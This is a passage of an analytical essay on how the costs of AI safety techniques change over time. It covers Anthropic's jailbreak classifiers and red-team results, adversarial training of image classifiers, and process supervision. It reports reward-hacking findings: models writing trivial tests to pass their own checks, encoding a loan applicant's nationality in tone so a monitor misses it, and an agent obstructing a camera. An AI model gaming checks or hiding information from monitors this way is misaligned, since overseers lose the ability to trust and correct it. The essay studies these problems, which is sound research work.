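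Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the work, adds that the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a week-long public trial that Anthropic held in February 2025, 339 people got past at least one of eight questions. Four of them got past all eight, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

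All of this happened before adoption. In February 2025 Anthropic was still preparing to put the classifiers into its products, and by May it had done so. The drop in refusals from 44% to 1.74% therefore came from the ordinary work of turning a prototype into a sellable product. However, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the production classifiers were smaller than those in the public trial and had a lower target for false alarms, so they might have been less robust than the trial implied.

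### Where the later savings came from

The next savings came after the classifiers had entered production. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems and gives the computing for each as a percentage of what the older design used. The last column counts serious jailbreaks, meaning those that drew answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

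| System | Computing | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cheap screen, then full classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Testers had found weaknesses in checking prompts and answers separately, so the researchers first switched to a single classifier that checked each answer together with its prompt. This required a larger model for the answers than before, which increased the computing needed by 50%.

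Rebuilding that classifier on a newer small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and running it more efficiently cut the computing it needed to about a third. Much of this reduction probably comes from general progress, since Anthropic would have developed Haiku 4.5 anyway.

The researchers also put a cheap screen in front of the full classifier. The screen can afford to be suspicious, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the cost of such a system as

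c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of running the screen on all traffic, c₂ is the cost of running the full classifier on all traffic, and f is the share of traffic that the screen passes on. In the 2026 system the screen cost about a third as much as the full classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ = 1, the total is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The screen accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, because it has to process everything. Even a free full classifier would have saved only another 23%.

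By this calculation, the screen should have cut the extra computing by a factor of 2.3. With the threefold reduction from the newer classifier, the total reduction would be a factor of 6.9, but the paper reports 5.4. The inputs are approximate, and the formula may leave out some of the computing needed to run the system.

Since most of the remaining cost was in the screen, the researchers replaced it with something almost free. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds them up:

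p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, σ turns the sum into a probability, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The guarded model computes h anyway. In the paper's worked example, a probe on a model with 46 layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

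The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. With c₁ close to zero, the computing required is about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier 0.433, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. If the probe had still passed on 10%, the reduction would have been only about fourfold. For the traffic the probe passes on, the system combines its score with the full classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, and on a fixed set of past attacks they did better together than either did alone.

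The extra computing fell about 43-fold from its peak of 150%. The newer classifier and its more efficient software account for a factor of three, and the redesign accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. This is unusually good evidence that engineering reduces the computing a safety technique needs, because most of the fall came from changes to the technique itself.

The timing supports the claim about adoption less clearly. Running classifiers on live traffic gave Anthropic a reason to reduce the computing they needed, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the original overhead and refusal rate had limited the system's viability. However, the earlier probe study used Claude 3 Sonnet models and an early version of the 2025 training data, which suggests that work on probes began before the classifiers entered production. The technique was not an industry standard at the time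 either, since Anthropic's May 2025 report states that most developers did not yet guard their models this way. OpenAI used its own two-stage system in 2025, which quickly checked the topic before running a classifier that needed more computing. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that Google DeepMind has also deployed probes as a first stage. One company's need to run the system every day seems to have been enough to reduce the overhead.

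### The headline figures

Anthropic's new system refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older design, according to a table in the 2026 paper. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* instead describes an 87% drop, because it compares the 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, which was measured differently. The earlier figure is a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals across a small sample of conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the new system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last redesign raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%, though the traffic came from different models and periods.

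Developers also partly choose their refusal rates. For the first three systems in the table, Anthropic set the thresholds so that the classifiers, or the full classifier on its own, would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. When a developer fixes the refusal rate in advance, a better classifier mainly reduces jailbreaks or computing. Some users can also face many more refusals than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions, and the later probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

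The 1% figure depends on which model the classifiers guard. Anthropic calculated it for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. On a model that takes a fifth as much computing to run, the same classifiers would add about 5%. The original 23.7% was for a mid-sized model, so part of the apparent fall could come from the change of model. The table therefore compares the computing used by the classifiers themselves, which fell about 29-fold. This is slightly more than the headline fall, so the change of model doesn't explain it.

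The evidence on protection is encouraging but rests on few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. Testers found one, but even if attempts are independent, there would be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none if the newer system were no better. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 in 993,000, less than half the older rate of 13 in 695,000. However, Anthropic changed half of the test questions and the payment scheme between the older and newer tests, and experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute screen. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the system using the least computing is the most robust, but nothing suggests that Anthropic saved computing by weakening protection.

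Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that an attacker who fools a weak first stage never faces the strong one. They had not tested their probes against people trying to do that, a gap that the 1,700 hours of testing on the 2026 system partly filled.

### Wider filters on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with classifiers that covered much more. They looked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier triggered, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

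Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer confident that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and the models could now do more of the scientific work. Its classifiers could not yet precisely separate harmless biology from dangerous biology, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), holding the stronger model back until the classifiers improved would have delayed its release by weeks or months. Using the weaker model for these requests was a performance tax, in Leike's terms, which Anthropic accepted to avoid a time-to-deployment tax.

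Users noticed at once, and Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to Opus. Anthropic later suspended access to the model and restored it at the start of July with a new classifier that could cause more false positives, as Montti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

Wider coverage therefore raised the cost again, though it is hard to say by how much. The earlier 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions, which can contain many queries. At 0.05% per query, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of triggering the filter. Most sessions are probably much shorter, so the rate per query has probably gone up. However, users lose less when they get an answer from a weaker model than when they get a refusal. Anthropic's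 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company also charges customers for some requests that its biology classifiers stop before any answer appears, partly to deter coordinated attacks.

Much of the increase was temporary. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

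The next model, Fable 5.1, brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. That figure overstates how much more accurate the classifiers had become, because the drop came partly from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor. As models become more dangerous, a classifier may have to block more borderline requests even as it improves.

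Anthropic reports that its retrained biology classifier raises 85% fewer false alarms, but it doesn't report the share of harmful requests the classifier misses. It says only that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Without the miss rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better separating harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much from flagging fewer requests of both kinds.

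Since June, Anthropic has also asked Claude, after each response, to briefly assess whether the conversation was harmful (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). This takes little extra computing because, like the probes, it reuses computation that the model has already done. On Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is 20 times the blocking system's entire refusal rate, but it is tolerable because the assessment comes after the answer and helps to decide which conversations people should review. By October, the assessments had found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

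## Adversarial training of image classifiers, where a cheap version lost the protection

Anthropic could tell that its cheaper misuse classifiers still worked because it kept paying people to attack them. Adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, shows how protection can be lost without that kind of check. The computation it required fell enormously between 2017 and 2020, but some of the versions that needed less computation gave no real protection, even though they still resisted the attack used to train them. The technique was never widely used commercially, and university researchers did most of the work on it, so industry adoption cannot explain the drop in computation.

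### How adversarial training works

A classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy that a person can't tell from the original. An attacker makes the copy by changing many pixels very slightly, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error. To defend against this, a developer using adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most misleads the model, then trains the model on the changed image with the correct label.

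Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the model's error. The attacker picks the change δ from a set S of allowed changes to make the error as large as possible, and training adjusts θ to make that worst-case error as small as possible on average. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For these photographs, S normally contains every change that alters each colour value by at most ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

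Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε).

Each step moves every colour value by α in whichever direction raises the error, then cuts back any change beyond the limit. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with α = 2. A step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training update, so training with k steps plus the update itself takes roughly k + 1 times as much computing, or eight times for k = 7. In practice, it took about seven times as long. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for the seven-step method.

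Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered ("clean") images. The network used by Mądry and colleagues labelled 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training, but 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests, that attack reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to zero.

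### Whether the lost accuracy is avoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a simple artificial task. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time and which an attacker can hardly change. It also has many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label but together identify it more than 99% of the time. An attacker can make all the weak features point to the wrong label by shifting each one slightly.

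Take 100 clean examples. In about five of them the strong feature is misleading, and an accurate classifier has to side with the weak features. Attacking the other 95 produces the same kind of conflict, except that now the strong feature is right, and the classifier has no way to tell the two situations apart. If it is 99% accurate on clean examples, it can side with the strong feature in at most one of the five clean conflicts. It will therefore be right on at most a fifth of the 95 attacked examples, which is 19% of the total. In general, a classifier with clean error rate e has an accuracy under attack of at most

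e × p / (1 − p),

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack, so giving up four points of clean accuracy buys a great deal of protection.

More data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself. But the proof is about an artificial task, and photographs may not be like it. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into images the model gets wrong even without an attack and images it gets right but that a small change can make it get wrong. For Mądry and colleagues' network, these were about 13% and 41% of images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues' method, TRADES, lets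 a developer choose how much of one kind of error to accept in order to reduce the other.

### From three days to twelve minutes

An ordinary training update already works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affects the error. Extending that calculation one layer further, to the pixels, gives the next step of the attack with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues used this to create "free" adversarial training, which trains on each batch of images m times in a row, updating the model and the attack together, and makes only 1/m as many passes through the data. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The model scored 86.0% on clean images and 46.8% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the seven-step method.

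On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a two-step method took about 3.5 times as long as the free one but scored roughly four points higher both on clean images and under attack. Still, Shafahi and colleagues could train a robust ImageNet model in two days on one workstation with four processors, whereas an earlier team had used 128.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reduced the attack to a single step. Researchers had dismissed this as useless because Mądry and colleagues had found that models trained that way resisted only one-step attacks. Wong and colleagues got it to work by starting the step from a random point within the allowed range. They also borrowed general methods for training networks quickly, mainly lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer passes through the data. The table shows their results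 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, original recipe | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 |
| Seven steps, quick recipe | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| "Free", quick recipe | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| One step with random start, quick recipe | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| One step without random start, quick recipe | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |

(The original model faced a slightly weaker attack than the others.)

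Training time fell about 400-fold, but mostly because of changes that also speed up ordinary training. The quick recipe and a smaller network cut the time for the seven-step method 72-fold. The number of calculations per update, a better measure of the alignment tax, fell from eight to two, so the extra computing dropped from about 700% to 100%. The faster method also protected less well than the seven-step method, with accuracy under attack almost five points lower under the same quick recipe.

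### Catastrophic overfitting

The one-step version without a random start trained as fast as the working version and was more accurate on clean images, but it misclassified every attacked image. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it through a training run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). For about 22 passes through the data, the model resisted one-step and multi-step attacks about equally well. Then, within a single pass, its accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

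A one-step attack relies on the error continuing to rise in a straight line away from the original image. Training can defeat it by curving the error surface so that the error is low where the step lands but high somewhere nearby. In one example from *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a model trained against changes of size 8 still withstood changes of size 6 in the attack's direction after the collapse, but changes of size 2 often fooled it.

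The training figures don't reveal the problem. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved copies of a model every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the parameters gradually from an average of recent values, which was robust, to the collapsed values. Along the whole path, the training error stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while robustness fell by about 70%, so reducing the training error would do little to move the model back.

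The model was becoming an ordinary classifier again, which costs less, but someone who tracked only training time, clean accuracy and resistance to the training attack would have concluded that the cost of protection was disappearing. An estimate of a safety technique's cost is therefore useful only if someone measures the benefit again on the new version, with a test that wasn't used to develop it.

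The attack used to test a model must also be strong enough. Wong and colleagues caught collapses by running a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each pass. But in Pan's experiments, a three-step attack put accuracy at 86% when a ten-step attack broke the model. In one failed run, even a ten-step check on held-out images showed no problem, although the model had lost its robustness on the test images. Researchers now mostly rely on AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as safe only if all four fail. Its settings are fixed, so a defender cannot choose ones that make a model look good. For eleven robust ImageNet models listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy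 was 2.3 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step PGD attack.

### What the repairs cost

Early fixes only partly worked. Wong and colleagues could stop training just before the collapse, which kept accuracy under attack at 38.9% but left clean accuracy at 71.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start worked for changes of up to 9 but failed completely at 10, and that free training also collapsed when the allowed changes were large enough. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* that, with longer training, the random start only postponed the collapse, from about the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, which penalises bends in the model's error surface, prevented the collapse but made one-step training about three times slower, which removed much of its speed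 advantage.

Later repairs need less computing. Teymourian and colleagues' warning signal compares two gradients that training already calculates, and in one run it began to fall about 50 batches before the damage showed. Pan's method keeps a running average of the model's parameters and returns to it whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack drops more than eight points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of the four runs with it did. Pan acknowledges that four runs are few, and a true failure rate of up to 53% would be consistent with them. Raising the threshold from eight points to ten cut one run's final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.6% to 7.9%.

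A repair that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tested more than twenty fast methods with the same networks and training settings. NuAT was one of the best on CIFAR-10, with 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories, it scored only 14.4%, while the best fast methods scored over 26%. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast method should work on every dataset with the same settings, because tuning it for each new one uses up the computing it was supposed to save.

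By late 2026 the best fast methods had caught up with multi-step training on these small benchmarks. Pan's method scored 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 27.2% on CIFAR-100, about the same as a strong multi-step method or slightly better. It took just over an hour, while standard multi-step training took about two. The dependable saving was therefore about half the training time, much less than the early comparisons had suggested.

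### The accuracy penalty since 2019

Clean accuracy has recovered more slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary classifiers, because papers on robustness rarely report what the same network achieves without robustness training. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exactly matching ordinary classifier, the average loss in clean accuracy was 7.9 points, the same as Mądry and colleagues' loss in 2017.

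That average mixes old and new models. In 2019, the average robust model on ImageNet was 25 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier. In 2024, the latest year in the data, the gap was 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the trend depends on the starting year, because the gap was 6 points in 2018, 12 in 2019 and 8 in 2024.

Protection improved at the same time. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 93.6% of clean images right and 75.3% under AutoAttack. It beats Mądry and colleagues' network on both measures, even though AutoAttack is a tougher test than the one they used. The accuracy lost for a given level of protection has clearly fallen. But part of the improvement came from larger networks, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models used extra training data, so some of the performance tax has been replaced by a higher development tax. The best ImageNet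 model gets 62.1% under attack and 78.8% on clean images, which is still 12 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

Researchers are still finding improvements, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method with higher clean and robust accuracy than standard PGD training. But the accuracy penalty has shrunk by less than half on ImageNet and has not clearly shrunk on CIFAR-10, while one-step training removed about six sevenths of the extra computing where it worked. We would expect this difference if part of the penalty comes from the task itself, as Tsipras and colleagues argued, because faster training cannot make an unreliable feature safe to use.

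## Grading reasoning steps, a technique that lost its place

If adoption makes a technique cheaper, a technique that developers don't adopt should fall behind. This may have happened to process supervision, which trains a model by grading each step of its reasoning. The alternative, outcome supervision, grades only the final answer. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI expected process supervision to be safer, and in 2023 OpenAI found that it also gave better results in mathematics. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had tried the method and dropped it, and grading final answers became the standard way to train reasoning models.

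### Why grading steps seemed safer

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues gave two main reasons for grading reasoning steps. People have to understand a step before they can approve it, so training favours reasoning that people can follow. A model rewarded only for results may learn strategies that nobody understands, as long as the results look good.

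The other reason is tampering. An assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by gradually steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its own, a later change in users' preferences does not raise the earlier action's grade, so training does not favour the manipulation. The same logic applies to a scheming model that behaves well now to gain an advantage later.

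Neither reason is a guarantee. Uesato and colleagues warned that written reasoning may not match the computation that produces the answer, especially when a model could gain from deception. Grading the reasoning can also teach a model to write whatever its graders rate highly.

### Two experiments in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave annotators a problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the model's first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

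The table shows how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning error. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model trained on either final answers or steps.

| Training | Choice of answer | Wrong answers | Reasoning errors behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
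| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained on final answers alone got nearly as many answers right, and they needed only one to four tokens of human-written label per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But their correct answers far more often came with faulty reasoning. The error rates are noisy. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if an error counted only when both raters reported it, and 6.5% if one rater were enough.

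The step labels added little. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet it agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Apparently it could recognise a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer. Reinforcement learning did as well with this model as with the step reward model, with reasoning error rates of 3.4% and 3.8% respectively. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. In other areas, as with the manipulative assistant, bad behaviour can improve the result.

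Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger comparison on harder problems, with about 80 times as many human step labels (800,000). They had a model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. With the step reward model, the chosen solution was right for 78% of a representative set of test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision, which implies about 72% for the outcome reward model. The gap widened as the number of solutions per problem grew.

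OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes this as a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", and suggests that it could lead more developers to adopt the method. The claim holds for the performance tax, but the development tax was large because people had to produce all those labels. The comparison also tested how well a reward model picks among finished solutions, not how well it supplies the reward during reinforcement learning.

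### Why DeepSeek dropped step grading

DeepSeek used a simpler method than grading steps to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer and the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

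DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning step-level reward models:

1. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people cannot label enough of them.
3. The model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found that a step-level reward model was good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning its benefit was small compared with the extra computing. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since the method could have a negative tax for choosing answers and a positive one for training. DeepSeek gave no scores for its failed attempts, so outsiders cannot judge how far they fell short. It also wrote that these failures did not mean the approach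 could not work.

The third reason, that a model can exploit a learned reward model, applies to grading final answers as well as steps, so it doesn't support outcome supervision in general. For the same reason, DeepSeek also refused to use learned reward models to grade final answers in mathematics and code. A simple program can check those answers instead, but no such program can check each step of ordinary written reasoning.

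Some of the exploitation came from how researchers combined the grades. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes models that learned to write steps of general thinking instead of attempting the solution, because training added up the rewards for all the steps. Suppose ten harmless but useless steps earn 0.3 each and a correct three-step solution earns 0.9 per step. The totals are 3.0 and 2.7, so the useless steps score higher. Judging each solution by its worst step gives 0.3 and 0.9, so the correct solution scores higher. Engineers can fix this kind of fault, which suggests that early trials made step grading look worse than it had to. But the fix was incomplete. The researchers also added rewards for correct final answers, yet one run still collapsed after 365 training steps when they doubled the weight of the step rewards.

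DeepSeek and supporters of process supervision also had different goals. DeepSeek wanted to leave the model free to discover "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that R1-Zero's habit of stopping to correct itself would not have emerged if step rewards had tightly controlled its reasoning. Supporters of process supervision wanted to prevent that freedom, because people may be unable to check a strategy they would never have thought of.

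DeepSeek did grade the reasoning to some extent. R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1 the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Near the end of training, a safety reward model also scored the reasoning along with the answer.

### Limiting optimisation to one step

The same month, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that grading steps is not enough to get the safety benefit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studied multi-step reward hacking, in which a model's early action sets up a later one so that it earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want.

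Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. Leaving aside any discount for delay, it chooses the first action to maximise

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", chooses each action to maximise only

r + a,

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually follows. The model can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

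In the first experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not thoroughness, and this grade had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks, and the program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. In ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests earn 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the grade alone, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't favour trivial tests.

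The models behaved as this predicts. Those trained the ordinary way learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, and scored well on their own tests but badly on hidden, high-quality ones. The MONA models had a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. The setting was artificial, though, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

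The second experiment is closer to scheming. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

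The monitor did not cause the concealment, since the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. The model probably did this because it already tended not to mention nationality before the training.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a block go in, so the agent could obstruct the camera's view and score twice. The agent did this more often when it was trained to look further ahead. But when the overseer's estimates were poor, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all.

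Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same step-level grades, so the grades alone did not prevent the hacks. Hacking depended on whether later rewards influenced earlier actions. When Uesato and colleagues trained with step grades in 2022, they treated each step as a separate episode, so later rewards could not influence earlier steps. Versions that add up rewards across steps lose that protection.

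MONA reduces performance almost by definition. A model trained this way would probably never find anything like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In theory, MONA causes no loss if the overseer has perfect foresight, but nobody has measured the loss for a commercial model. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that stores the expected test outputs. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using it on today's systems, where they think the danger from incomprehensible strategies is still limited.

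### Cheaper step labels and the state of the method in 2026

Researchers have meanwhile cut the cost of step grading. A method called Math-Shepherd replaced human labels by having a model finish a solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. OmegaPRM uses a similar idea with a more efficient search. *PRO-Step* (2026) lists both as the work that scaled up step grading after Lightman's experiment.

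These labels are cheap because they come from outcomes, but relying on outcomes removes much of what made step grading attractive for safety. A step now earns reward for leading to an accepted answer, whether or not anyone can understand the step. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA, and they tested a similar shortcut on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision on each rewritten application, then graded the application by scoring the result. The model again learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone.

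This is some of the clearest evidence for the counterargument in these histories, although the technique had never become standard. Engineers who cared about accuracy found a much cheaper source of labels, and in mathematics they lost little by switching, because sound steps and right answers usually go together. The loss would be greater for an AI agent that sends emails or manages accounts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that an agent's individual actions are not clearly right or wrong, so researchers have to estimate their correctness from eventual outcomes.

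Cheap labels can also come from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. These labels avoid this problem because Lean checks each step regardless of what comes after it. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses them to train a model that grades proofs in ordinary prose. But Lean can check only statements that someone can express formally, which excludes most of the decisions in which a model might scheme.

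Step grading is therefore an active research topic in 2026 and has spread well beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* applies it to systems that look up documents before answering, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology. It is much less clear whether leading developers have brought it back into their main training recipes. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, but still describes a learned step grader as a problematic main source of reward. The usual motive has also shifted to making answers more reliable and learning more efficient, and a developer with those aims has no particular reason to keep human approval in the process.

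### How adoption raises the relative cost of the alternatives

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Researchers had most of the algorithms for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks require. The networks became popular only after researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

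Success then made other ideas harder to pursue. Chip designers optimised for matrix multiplication. Capsule networks, a different design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on these specialised chips. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to show how an idea would have fared on different hardware.

The economist W. Brian Arthur had analysed a more general version of this in the 1980s. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and each mildly prefers one of two technologies. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more attractive to the next buyer, for instance because experience improves it. If one technology gets far enough ahead by chance, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. The market is then locked in, possibly to the technology that would have been worse if both had been used equally.

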